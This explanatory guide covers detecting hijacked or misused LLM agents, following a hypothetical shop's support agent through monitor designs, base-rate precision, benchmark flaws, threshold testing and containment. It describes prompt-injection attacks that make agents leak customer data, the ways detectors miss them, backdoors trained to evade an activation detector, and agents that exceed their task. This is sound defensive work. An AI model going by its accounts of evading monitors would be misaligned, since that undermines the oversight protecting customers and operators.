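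The time it takes to build a baseline depends on how busy the agent is. The shop handles 1,300 emails in under 20 minutes, while a coding agent that runs 20 times a working day would need 13 weeks to produce as many runs. Rare requests take longer to record. The shop needs about 3/*p* runs to have a 95% chance of recording at least one example of a request that makes up a share *p* of its traffic. For a request that arrives once in 10,000 emails, that is 30,000 runs, or about seven hours. A baseline recorded in June, however much traffic it covers, will not include requests that customers make only after Christmas, so the shop should expect extra alarms during its first year.

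An attack during the learning period is more dangerous than a gap. TraceAegis assumes that new data can add to the learned relationships between tools but never cancel them, so if the training records included a hijacked run, its sequence would count as normal from then on. The shop should have somebody review unusual runs before adding them to the records. It should also rebuild the baseline after a change to the model, instructions or tools, because the old one would still accept sequences that the agent no longer has reason to use.

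TraceAegis examines a run's whole sequence of calls, so the version Liu and colleagues tested reports misuse to investigators but doesn't stop the first harmful call. It would also miss a dishonest customer whose claim follows the usual sequence and meets the usual conditions.

### Classifiers that read the content of tool calls

A baseline needs only normal runs. If the shop also has examples of attacks, it can train a classifier, a program that learns to tell attacks from normal runs. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, May 2026) tested whether a classifier needs the text of tool calls or only metadata, such as which tools the agent used and how long their outputs were.

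Zavrak used the text by turning the inputs and output of each call into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. A program combined the embeddings for a whole session and classified the session as harmless or attacked. The main data came from RAS-Eval, which has 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions on 80 tasks.

The table shows the results for one type of neural network as AUROC, the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen attacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier would have an AUROC of 1.

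| What the classifier sees | Tested on tasks it saw in training | Tested on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Text of inputs and outputs | 0.992 | 0.891 |

The metadata classifier scored well only when the same tasks appeared in training and testing, because it had learned which tools went with which tasks. A vendor that tests its detector on tasks it was trained on could easily overrate it in the same way, so the shop should ask for results on tasks the detector has never seen.

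Simpler classifiers did better than neural networks on the same embeddings. The best, XGBoost, scored 0.975 on new tasks in RAS-Eval and caught 93% of attacked sessions while flagging 7% of harmless ones. On ATBench, a second collection with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, no classifier scored above 0.784. Even the RAS-Eval score may be too high, because the harmless sessions came from eight language models but the attacked ones all came from one. Zavrak couldn't rule out that the classifier had partly learned to recognise that model's style.

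The classifier is weakest against attacks that change only the inputs of tools, which are the ones the shop most needs to catch. In one test, a neural network caught only 37% of these, compared with 87% of attacks that changed both inputs and outputs. Replacing one file name or identifier with another barely alters the embedding. A hijacked support agent makes a similar change when it looks up customer 5,120 instead of customer 4,471. A fixed rule that compares the two numbers would catch this every time, so the shop shouldn't replace its rules with a classifier.

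Zavrak's detector needs the complete session, so it can't stop the reply that ends a run. It can still alert the shop to a theft, perhaps in time to stop the next one. It also needs labelled examples. A neural network scored 0.94 on RAS-Eval with all the training labels and 0.80 with a tenth of them. A shop that has never confirmed an attack would have to start with its own test attacks.

### Comparing actions with the request

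A hijacked agent does something its user didn't ask for, so a detector can compare each action with the request. AlignmentCheck, another part of LlamaFirewall, uses a second language model for this comparison. After each step, the second model receives the user's goal, the agent's earlier reasoning and tool calls, and its latest action. It decides whether that action serves the goal. If the action doesn't, the harness can stop the run before the tool call takes effect.

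Chennabasappa and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck on 600 scenarios of their own, half of them attacks. With Meta's Llama 4 Maverick as the second model, it caught about 83% of the hijackings with a false-positive rate of 2.5%. They then applied both AlignmentCheck and PromptGuard 2, a small classifier that scans incoming text for familiar attack phrases, to stored runs from AgentDojo.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
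|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

The AgentDojo runs all used one style of attack, and the attackers could not adapt to the defence, so the shop would probably get worse results than these. In one published example, two checks took 0.9 and 1.5 seconds. At that speed, checking three tool calls would add roughly three to four seconds to each email, which customers would not notice. Cost matters more than the delay, because small models produced many more false alarms, so the shop would need a large model for every check.

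An attacker can also try to hijack the second model. AlignmentCheck makes this harder by withholding the tools' outputs from the second model, so it never reads the hostile web page or document directly. It relies instead on the agent's actions and reasoning, which often show why the agent is doing something. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models' visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable signal of what they are doing.

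AlignmentCheck's standard instructions tell the second model to give the agent the benefit of the doubt and to accept any action related to the goal. This reduces false alarms, but the check would probably accept a refund of the wrong amount, because it is closely related to the customer's request for a refund.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, compare actions with the request in a different way. If an agent would take the same action without ever seeing its user's request, something else must be directing it. At each step, MELON does the following:

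1. It runs the agent's model as usual and holds the resulting tool call.
2. It runs the model again on the same tool outputs, but replaces the user's request with a neutral one, such as summarising the material and following any instructions in it.
3. It saves any tool calls from this second, "masked" run.
4. It compares the held call with all the saved ones, using embeddings. If any pair is similar enough, it stops the agent.

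MELON saves the masked run's tool calls from earlier steps because that run may follow an injected instruction immediately, while the real agent finishes some of the user's work first.

On AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o, MELON cut the average success rate of four types of attack from 16% to 0.24%. The share of tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack also fell, from 80% to 68%. MELON wrongly stopped nine of the 97 harmless tasks, a false-positive rate of 9.3%. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these tasks really are dangerous, and they may be right, but MELON still blocked work that users wanted done.

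MELON can do the masked run alongside the real one, so it adds little delay, but it roughly doubles the cost of using the model. It also compares only tool calls. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON missed across three models, and 73% of them aimed to change what the agent told its user, for example by making it recommend an expensive purchase.

They also prove a limit on the error rate of an extended version that averages many masked runs. If the average similarity for harmless actions is *g* below the alarm threshold, the chance of a false alarm with *n* masked runs is at most *e*<sup>−2*ng*²</sup>. For 100 runs and a *g* of 0.2, that is about 0.03%. The same formula limits the chance of missing an attack whose average similarity is *g* above the threshold. The proof assumes that the masked runs make independent errors, but runs of the same model on the same text will often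 make the same mistake. A hundred extra runs for each step would also be far too expensive for the shop.

Like CaMeL, both detectors assume that a trusted user gives the agent its task, and this causes problems for both in the shop. If AlignmentCheck treats the email as the user's goal, and the email openly asks for somebody else's record, the theft will appear to serve that goal. The shop can avoid this by writing the goal itself, for example "help this customer with this customer's own orders".

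MELON is harder to adapt. If it treats the email as a tool's output, the masked run will also follow an honest customer's refund request, and MELON will wrongly stop the agent. If it treats the email as the user's request, it will hide the email from the masked run, along with any injection in it, so MELON will miss the injection. MELON could still protect the shop from hostile text elsewhere, such as in a courier's tracking notes.

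### Signals inside the model

The detectors described so far examine what a model reads and writes. Someone who runs the model on their own machines can also measure its internal computation. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (April 2026) found that these lists tend to change smoothly from layer to layer for ordinary prompts and jump in unusual ways when a prompt contains an attack.

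Their detector first runs the model on 200 harmless examples of its normal work. For each layer, it subtracts the list of numbers entering the layer from the list leaving it, then records the average and standard deviation of each difference across the examples. For a new prompt, it measures how far each layer's differences are from those averages, giving more weight to differences that varied little across the harmless examples. It then combines the layers into one score, allowing for some layers' tendency to vary together. If the score exceeds a threshold, the model refuses before writing anything.

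The detector added less than 0.1% to the computation. Min and colleagues tested it on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It flagged every injection that consisted of ordinary text, whether the model was handling emails or answering questions about code. Malicious code was harder to detect among other code, and the detector caught 43–100% of these injections, depending on the model. It flagged 13–19% of harmless prompts in those tests, although the researchers had set the threshold to flag 10%.

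This detector can also recognise some backdoors. Depending on the model, an average of 0.7% to 9.4% of triggered prompts got past it across 14 combinations of backdoor and task. The two highest averages include a case in which the model misbehaved on clean prompts too, so the detector had little to compare. An attacker who knows the detector can train a backdoor to avoid it. In the most successful of three such attempts, 77% of triggered prompts got past the detector.

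The shop rents its model over the internet, so it can't see these numbers and would have to rely on its supplier to run such a detector. If it switched to an open model, it would need to calibrate the detector on its own emails, because calibrating on general examples didn't work for email in the tests. The detector would still be likely to miss misuse by staff. An employee who asks for a former partner's address writes an ordinary request, so there is no reason to expect the model to process it unusually.

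### A detector in use

Google sells a service that combines several of these methods. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three stages:

1. Fast statistical and machine-learning models go through the records of all sessions and pick out unusual ones.
2. A slower analysis reasons about each unusual session, decides whether it is a threat and writes an explanation.
3. A detailed examination covers the individual tool calls, their inputs and their history within the session.

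The service looks for misused tools, abuse of an agent's identity, agents that abandon their role, failures that spread from one agent to another, and runaway use of computing power. It works on copies of the agent's logs, so it doesn't delay the agent's replies, but it also can't block a harmful tool call. A security team sees the findings in Google's security dashboard and has to act on them.

Sending only unusual sessions to the second stage keeps the cost down. If the first stage flagged 1% of the shop's sessions, the slower second stage would analyse 1,000 a day instead of 100,000. But attacks that the first stage misses never reach the second. If the first stage caught 80% of attacks and the second recognised 90% of those, the service would catch 72% overall. These rates are invented, because Google publishes none for the service. Zavrak's results suggest asking whether the first stage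 analyses the text of tool calls or only counts and timings.

The service works only with agents that are built with Google's development kit, run on Google's platform and log full prompts and responses. Google currently supports only logs stored in the United States, which could rule the service out for a British shop whose traces contain customers' complaints. Customers must apply for access and then switch the service on for each agent.

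### Misuse that appears only across sessions

All the detectors above can judge a single session, but some misuse looks harmless until someone compares several. TechRadar describes a coding assistant that exposed a company's passwords in ten sessions over three weeks. A quality assurance engineer had asked it to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions were to fetch an access token from a settings file, which also held passwords for live systems and credentials for the personnel system. Each time, the assistant read the whole file and so sent its contents to an outside AI service.

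In each session, the assistant followed its instructions, so without a rule that looks for passwords, the session looked like a routine review. Such a rule might have caught the leak on the first day. Together, the ten sessions show that the project's instructions were at fault and would keep causing leaks until somebody changed them. In a new copy of the project that lacked the file, the assistant collected all the environment variables, which exposed more passwords. It then admitted the leak and advised replacing the passwords. This account comes from NordLayer, which sells the monitoring tool that found the problem.

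The shop faces a similar difficulty with refunds. A customer who reports one lost parcel is probably honest. Suppose 2% of parcels go missing and a customer reports all five of their parcels lost. If the losses were independent, the chance of that would be about three in a billion. But they may not be, because the same thief can steal several parcels left outside one block of flats. The pattern justifies a closer look, but it doesn't prove fraud.

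To see such patterns, the shop has to group its records by something that stays the same between sessions. A fraudster can open several accounts, so the shop should group claims by payment card, delivery address and similar wording as well as by account number. The detector can then keep running totals for each group without rereading every trace. The policy engine only has to look up a total, which adds almost no delay to a refund.

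Attacks through an agent's saved notes may do harm only weeks later, so each note should carry the number of the run that wrote it. An investigator can then go from the harmful session to the earlier run's trace and find the document that led to the note. The shop must still have that trace, so it should keep full traces for at least as long as its agent keeps notes.

### How model providers detect harmful users

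A model's provider can see patterns across customers that no single customer can. It can check individual requests for signs of harm and look for links between accounts, such as shared payment details or network addresses, or nearly identical prompts. Anthropic described one method, called Clio, in December 2024. A language model summarises each conversation without its personal details, and the system groups similar summaries for staff to examine. In one case, Clio exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's usage policy.

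Anthropic's best-known misuse case is a spying campaign it disclosed in November 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80–90% of the work. The operators claimed to be testing security for a legitimate company and gave the agent small tasks that looked innocent out of context.

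Anthropic says the operators' sustained activity eventually led it to detect them in mid-September 2025. It spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and warning the victims. The case shows that a provider can recognise an attack from its overall pattern when the individual requests look acceptable, though this can happen too late for some victims. Anthropic published few technical details, so outsiders can't judge how much earlier a better detector would have caught the campaign.

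The Record reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. The Iranian operators posed as seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. A request for help with one article looks like ordinary journalism, and the deception can be seen only when someone connects the seven names.

Providers can't do the shop's monitoring for it. The shop sends them many prompts full of names and addresses, but nothing in those prompts shows which employee may see which record. Providers also can't see an attacker who runs an open model on private computers. The shop may still receive that attacker's emails, and would have to recognise them from its own records.

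## Judging whether a detector is good enough

In published tests, many detectors catch more than 80% of attacks and flag only a few per cent of harmless runs. The share of the shop's alarms that will be real also depends on how rare attacks are, so the shop can't calculate it from those two figures alone.

### How many alarms are real

Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are real attacks. If *a* is the share of runs that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks the detector catches and *f* its false-positive rate, then

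precision = *ad* / (*ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

The top line counts attacks that raise an alarm. The bottom line adds the harmless runs that raise one.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and has a false-positive rate of 1%. Ten of the shop's 100,000 daily emails are hostile, so the detector catches 9.5 of them on average. It also flags 1% of the 99,990 harmless emails, which is about 1,000. The shop gets about 1,009 alarms a day, and only 0.94% of them are real. Checking them all at five minutes each would take about 84 hours.

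Catching more attacks would barely raise the detector's precision. If it caught all ten, its precision would be 0.99%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise precision to 1.9%. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could raise only 9.5 false ones a day, a false-positive rate of about 0.0095%.

The table shows the precision of a detector that catches 95% of attacks.

| Attacks per 100,000 runs | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives | 0.01% false positives |
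|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 2,000 | 66% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 0.94% | 8.7% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.47% | 4.5% |

In the last row, the shop has hardened its agent so well that only one email every two days hijacks it. If the detector looks for hijacked runs and has a false-positive rate of 1%, only about one alarm in 2,100 is real. The hardening is still worthwhile because fewer customers come to harm, but it makes each alarm less likely to be real. The shop must therefore choose what to detect. A filter on incoming mail looks for all ten hostile emails, including those that fail, while a detector that looks for harmful tool calls may have only one case to find every two days.

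Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) made this argument about attacks on computer networks. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging evidence without considering how rare the thing in question is. In Axelsson's example, a medical test is right 99% of the time, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

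Axelsson imagined a small network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that caught both would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Several detectors of the time had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, though a few came close to what was needed. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators would stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings were false.

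The calculation assumes that each intrusion affects one event, but Axelsson acknowledges that some attackers leave more evidence. If one person sends the shop ten similar emails, a single correct alarm may be enough to find the other nine.

### Tests with too many attacks

Researchers rarely test detectors of hijacked agents under these conditions. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (October 2026) audited eleven works on detectors that read agents' traces, including TraceAegis, LlamaFirewall and Zavrak's classifier. In test sets that mixed harmless runs with attacks or other anomalies, the attacks and anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. None of the eleven works varied that share. Six included no test on data from a second benchmark or source, and only one included attackers who adapt to the detector. The audit wasn't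 a systematic review, so it may have missed relevant work.

*DriftNet* (2026), by Pinjari and Saint-Germain, is one of the eleven. Its detector missed 12 attacks and raised 14 false alarms in 1,722 test runs. Because 45% of those runs were attacks, about 98% of its alarms were real. At the same error rates, about 0.7% of its alarms in the shop would be real.

Abbasi and colleagues also ran their own experiments on two benchmarks. AgentDrift contains 12,536 synthetic runs in email, banking, web, coding and medical settings. It includes "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. They also used 2,294 hijacked and 392 harmless runs from AgentDojo, recorded with five commercial models.

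The researchers trained several detectors and set each one's threshold, the score at which it raises an alarm, so that it flagged 80% of the attacks in the training data. They also tested AlignmentCheck, the part of LlamaFirewall that compares an agent's actions with the user's goal, using its published instructions and decision rule. The table shows the results on AgentDrift. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the last column shows the precision for the shop, calculated with the precision formula.

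| Detector | AUROC | Attacks caught | Harmless runs flagged | Precision if 2% of runs are attacks | Precision at the shop's 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on tools and behaviour | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 7.6% | 0.04% |
| Neural network that reads the order of tools | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% | 0.15% |
| Classifier that reads all the words | 0.999 | 76% | 0% | At least 77% | At least 1.9% |
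| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 85% | 22% | 7.3% | 0.04% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87% | 31% | 5.4% | 0.03% |

At a 2% attack rate, the detector with an AUROC of 0.879 would still raise 12 false alarms for every correct one. AlignmentCheck's false-positive rate is also far above the 2.5% that Chennabasappa and colleagues measured on their own scenarios with a different model.

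The word-based classifier flagged none of the 825 harmless test runs. With a sample of that size, the true rate of false positives could still be as high as 0.4%, so the classifier's precision is given as a minimum. Its success is also weak evidence that it can detect hijacking, because the language model that generated AgentDrift used different wording for different types of run, and the classifier learned the wording. For example, the term "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary harmless training runs but in fewer than 5% of attacked ones.

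Precision also depends on which harmless runs are in the test. The logistic regression flagged 12% of ordinary runs and 39% of hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. A vendor could triple its reported precision by leaving out the hard negatives. For the shop, these might include a customer asking about a present her sister ordered, or a forwarded message from a courier.

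### New tools and new surroundings

An agent may also use tools that were not in the detector's training data. Abbasi and colleagues hid a growing share of the tool names from their detectors at test time and changed nothing else. When every tool was familiar, the neural network ranked runs best, followed by the logistic regression and then a simpler version that used only behaviour. With every name hidden, the order reversed. The neural network's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674, while the behaviour-only detector's stayed at 0.830. The rankings crossed when roughly half the tool calls were unfamiliar.

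When tool names were hidden, the neural network's false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. The network represented every unknown tool with a placeholder that had never appeared in training, which made harmless runs look like attacks. Randomly replacing a fifth of the tool names with the placeholder during training kept the rate between 5% and 7%, however many names were hidden. The shop should ask whether a vendor trains its detector in a similar way. If not, adding a new tool for booking returns could cause a flood of false alarms.

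Thresholds can fail even without this defect. Abbasi and colleagues rebuilt DriftNet from its published description, and their version flagged 0.1% of harmless runs in familiar settings. They then retrained it five times, each time leaving out one of the five settings and testing on that one. The share of harmless runs flagged rose to between 5% and 11% in three settings, and the share of attacks caught fell to 35% and 62% in the other two.

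Some detectors also relied on a superficial property of the text returned by tools, which an attacker can influence. When the researchers altered that property, the logistic regression caught 3% of attacks instead of 77%, and the neural network caught none. The researchers didn't check whether the altered attacks would still have hijacked an agent.

Scores fell most when detectors were tested on a different benchmark from the one they were trained on. Every detector trained on AgentDrift scored between 0.47 and 0.52 on AgentDojo, no better than guessing. The same types of detector scored between 0.74 and 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so most of them could recognise the attacks after training on similar data.

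AlignmentCheck needed no training on either benchmark and scored 0.93 on AgentDojo with both models. At a 2% attack rate, however, most of its alarms would be false, with a precision of 9.6% using Llama 3.3 and 32% using Claude Sonnet 5.5. The 32% figure is uncertain (margin of error 20% to 59%) because there were so few harmless runs. Meta had already tested AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo, so the scores may be slightly too high.

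The study shows that a high score on one benchmark isn't enough evidence to buy a detector. It doesn't prove that every published detector would fail on a new agent, because it covers only one pair of benchmarks, in one direction, and mostly simple detectors that the researchers built themselves.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Zhuowen Liu, 2026) found the same problem in filters that scan what tools return. Liu tested 15 of them on three benchmarks. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the filter PIGuard caught 95% of injections on the BIPIA benchmark but only 2% on AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA.

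False-positive rates were more consistent between benchmarks. Filters that flagged many harmless outputs on AgentDojo tended to do so on τ-bench too. The rates ranged from zero to over 90%. PIGuard gave its highest score to a message that said only that a password had been updated.

False alarms also accumulate over a run. PIGuard flagged 30% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs, but it would have interrupted 60% of the tasks because most tasks involve several outputs. Horizon-Labs, the filter that caught the most attacks on both agent benchmarks, flagged only 0.7% of τ-bench's harmless outputs and would have interrupted 1.6% of its tasks. At that rate, it would still interrupt 1,600 of the shop's customers a day.

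### A classifier that cleared nothing

A detector can also learn from the wrong mixture of examples. In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2026) trained a language model to recognise attacks in agents' traces. The model correctly answered 74% of the questions in a multiple-choice security test, but it labelled 10 of 15 harmless traces malicious, a false-positive rate of 66.7%, and the other five suspicious. It correctly labelled nine of 15 malicious traces.

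About 90% of the training data concerned attacks, so the model learned to treat almost any series of actions as an attack. When the actions were querying a database, making a PDF and emailing the report, it described them as data theft. Changing the instructions didn't fix this, and Del Rosario recommends retraining the model on balanced data or giving it reference examples.

The 66.7% false-alarm rate comes from only 15 harmless traces, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 88%. Zavrak cites it beside the 35,000 synthetic traces used in that project, which makes the test sound much larger than it was. Even at the lowest of those rates, the detector would be useless to the shop because it would raise about 38,000 false alarms a day.

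### How often agents meet attacks

The attack rate matters as much as the detector's error rates, but nobody has published a reliable attack rate for agents in everyday use. The best measurements cover web pages.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Checking the matches confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about eight per million. These pages belonged to only 285 hosts, so an agent's exposure depends heavily on which sites it visits.

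Many of the injections instructed AI systems to produce nonsense, and others were meant to stop them from copying personal or copyrighted material. Adding results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections, of which 13 were attempts to extract data. Khodayari and colleagues also fed injected pages to 13 models and asked for summaries. Smaller models followed the injection up to 8% of the time when they received plain text, and around 1% of the time or less when the page's structure was preserved.

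Google scanned several editions of the same archive for a study it published in 2026. It searched for known phrases, had its Gemini model judge the matches and then had people review the results. Most of the phrase matches were harmless, often articles explaining prompt injection, so Google's search ran into the base-rate problem. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute number, so the increase could be only a few pages. Google found little sophistication in the attacks but expects them to become more common and more advanced.

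Both studies would miss injections with unfamiliar wording, which skilled attackers have reason to use. Neither covers email, where an attacker can write to the shop knowing that its agent handles refunds. An attacker who publishes a web page doesn't know which agents will read it. The shop's rate of 100 attacks per million emails is an assumption, and the real rate could be much lower or higher.

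Surveys give far more alarming numbers, but they count organisations instead of runs, so a company whose agent was fooled once in ten million runs counts the same as one whose agent is fooled every day. IRONSCALES, an email security company, surveyed 501 US professionals, and 77% said an AI agent or tool had acted on malicious, misleading or unauthorised content in the past year. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports a survey by another vendor, Trellix, in which 95% of 600 security chiefs linked an agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident.

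### Choosing a threshold

A threshold should reflect what is normal for the agent, but many organisations say they don't know what that is. Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural detection, surveyed 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees and published the results in November 2026. It reported that 46% said they were not at all effective at establishing what behaviour is normal for agents. IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining ‘normal’ agent behavior* gives the figure as 43.6%.

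*Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that about two in five respondents rated their organisations very or extremely effective at spotting such behaviour. Roughly half had baselines for agents, compared with 76% for user sign-ins. These are respondents' opinions of their own organisations, collected by a company that benefits from the problem, but they still suggest that many buyers couldn't easily check a vendor's false-positive rate against their own records.

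Lowering a threshold catches more attacks but flags more harmless runs. Anthropic's automated check on its coding agent's actions shows this trade-off, with a second stage that reconsiders what the first flags. According to gu-log (2026), a blog that summarised Anthropic's results, the first stage alone flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, and both stages together wrongly blocked only 0.4%. But adding the second stage raised the share of real "overeager" actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 examples, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. If the shop's agent made three tool calls per email, a false-positive rate of 0.4% per call would still mean about 1,200 false alarms a day.

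A second stage helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If a second detector examined the shop's 1,009 alarms, kept 90% of the real ones and dismissed 99% of the false ones, about 19 alarms a day would remain, 46% of them real. In practice, a harmless run that triggers one detector is more likely to trigger another, so the shop should test the two together.

Whether 46% precision is good enough depends on the cost of mistakes. If checking an alarm costs £3 and each theft prevented saves £500, checking pays for itself whenever precision is above 0.6%. Even the original detector, at 0.94%, would meet that threshold. But this assumes that an employee examines the thousandth alarm as carefully as the first, and that the alarm comes in time to prevent the theft. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command despite having seen far fewer than a thousand requests.

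An alarm that blocks the agent automatically must meet a stricter standard, because each false alarm turns away an honest customer. The shop would refuse about 1,000 honest customers a day at a false-positive rate of 1%, and about ten at 0.01%.

### Testing a detector before it may block

The shop can learn most of what it needs to know by running the detector silently on its own traffic. This follows several of Abbasi and colleagues' recommendations to researchers.

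1. Decide what counts as an attack. The shop might count only runs in which the agent makes a harmful tool call, and record failed injections separately. It should also decide whether to measure false alarms per run or per tool call, since a vendor's figure may use the other one.

2. Set a limit on alarms. If one employee can check 100 a day at five minutes each, the detector may flag at most 0.1% of runs.

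3. Run the detector for two weeks without letting it affect the agent, and set the threshold at the score that only 0.1% of runs exceed. Nobody has to label the runs for this, because attacks are too rare to shift the threshold much.

4. Freeze the threshold and measure the false-positive rate over the next two weeks. A threshold usually looks better on the runs used to choose it. Staff should examine every alarm, since some may be real attacks.

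5. Plant attacks in a copy of the agent that uses invented customers. They should cover hijacking, misuse by staff and an agent that exceeds its task, with varied wording and the shop's own tools. Some should come from testers who know how the detector works and adapt to it. With 200 attacks, a result of 95% caught has a margin of error of about three points.

6. Test the difficult harmless cases separately, along with any tools the detector hasn't met. Then compare it with a simple search for suspicious phrases. If the search does equally well, the planted attacks are probably too easy.

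7. Calculate precision for several attack rates, such as 0.5, 10 and 100 per 100,000 runs, because the shop doesn't know the real one.

The fifth step is essential because a threshold chosen to limit alarms may catch few attacks. When Abbasi and colleagues reset thresholds this way in unfamiliar settings, without using labels, their neural network caught only 12–27% of attacks at a 2% attack rate.

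The fourth step needs enough runs. *PVDetector* (2026) sets its detector's threshold using 100 harmless queries, with a limit of 1% false positives. If one query in 100 raises a false alarm, the true rate could still be about 5%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, a tester needs about 30,000 harmless runs with no false alarms, which is fewer than the number of emails the shop gets in a day.

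A coding agent that runs 20 times a working day would need six years. Its owner can accept a higher false-positive rate, because a rate of 1% would produce only one false alarm a week. Precision would be just as low at the same attack rate, but someone could realistically check every alarm.

If the detector passes, the shop can let it hold suspicious refunds and replies for an employee to review. The shop should allow automatic blocking only for specific actions, such as sending one customer's address to another, where the detector raises very few false alarms. It should also limit blocking in case the detector goes wrong. For example, Anthropic's coding agent goes back to asking its user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

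The shop should keep planting test attacks after that and have staff read a random sample of the runs that raised no alarm. When it changes the model, the tools or the detector, it should run the detector silently again and repeat the tests.

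## Stopping a misused agent and recovering

When a detector raises an alarm, the harness can refuse the tool call, hold it until someone checks it, or let it run and notify staff. The right choice depends on how often the detector's alarms are correct and whether the action is reversible.

### Blocking an action or raising an alarm afterwards

Detectors that need a complete session can only raise an alarm afterwards. For those that check a tool call before it runs, the shop can work out when blocking is worthwhile. Let *p* be the detector's precision, *H* the harm if a real attack goes ahead, and *C* the cost of refusing an honest customer. Blocking pays when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or in other words when

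*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose refusing an honest customer costs the shop £10 in goodwill. A reply that leaks somebody's record does £500 of harm, and the shop can't recall it, so blocking saves money if more than about 2% of alarms are real. If the agent adds a wrong note to an order, an employee can correct it for £1, so blocking saves money only if more than about 91% of alarms are real. If 46% of a detector's alarms are real, it should therefore block the reply but only report the note.

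An action can also become harder to undo over time. The shop may be able to cancel a refund within an hour, but not after the thief has spent the money, so an alarm that arrives the next morning is of little use.

Holding a call inconveniences an honest customer less than refusing it, because the customer only waits a few minutes longer. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber recommends human approval for anything irreversible, including payments and messages to outsiders. The shop's agent sends 100,000 messages to outsiders a day, too many for people to approve each one, so the shop has to use a detector to select which ones to hold.

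Organizations also have to decide whether to suspend an agent while staff investigate. The SANS and AWS specialists recommend "circuit breakers", which suspend an agent as soon as it crosses a set threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm. According to Help Net Security, they reason that an agent won't stop to reconsider when it gets a warning, as a person might. OpenAI now gives its responders 30 minutes after one of its most severe alerts to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they must pause the activity.

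In 30 minutes, the shop's agent would answer about 2,100 more emails. The shop should therefore suspend the suspicious run immediately. It shouldn't stop the whole agent over a single alarm, because anyone could then shut down the shop's customer service by sending one obviously hostile email.

### Containing the support agent

Under the SANS and AWS guidance, the organisation contains the agent on four layers at once: it revokes the agent's credentials and suspends its sessions; blocks outgoing network traffic; disables the agent's tools and freezes its state; and restricts access to data while increasing logging. A script can do all of this within seconds, which helps when the agent may be attacking other systems. The shop automates the first two steps below and leaves the rest to an engineer, because the later steps interrupt service for everyone.

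Suppose the agent still has broad access, and one of the day's ten hostile emails arrives at 10:00.

1. *Hold the action (10:00:05).* The model requests a reply to an outside address. A fixed rule finds another customer's postal address in the text, and the harness holds the reply before it leaves.

2. *Suspend the session (10:00:06).* The harness stops the run but keeps its prompt, tool results and pending call, then pages the engineer on duty. Other runs continue. By 10:04 she has read the email and found four similar ones from that morning. At 9:20 the agent had answered one of them with a customer's phone number, which the rule doesn't look for. She pauses the whole agent, and new emails start to queue at about 69 a minute.

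3. *Revoke credentials (10:06).* She cancels the agent's keys to the database, mail server and refund system. Stopping the harness wouldn't be enough if someone had copied a key. The website keeps working because it has its own credentials.

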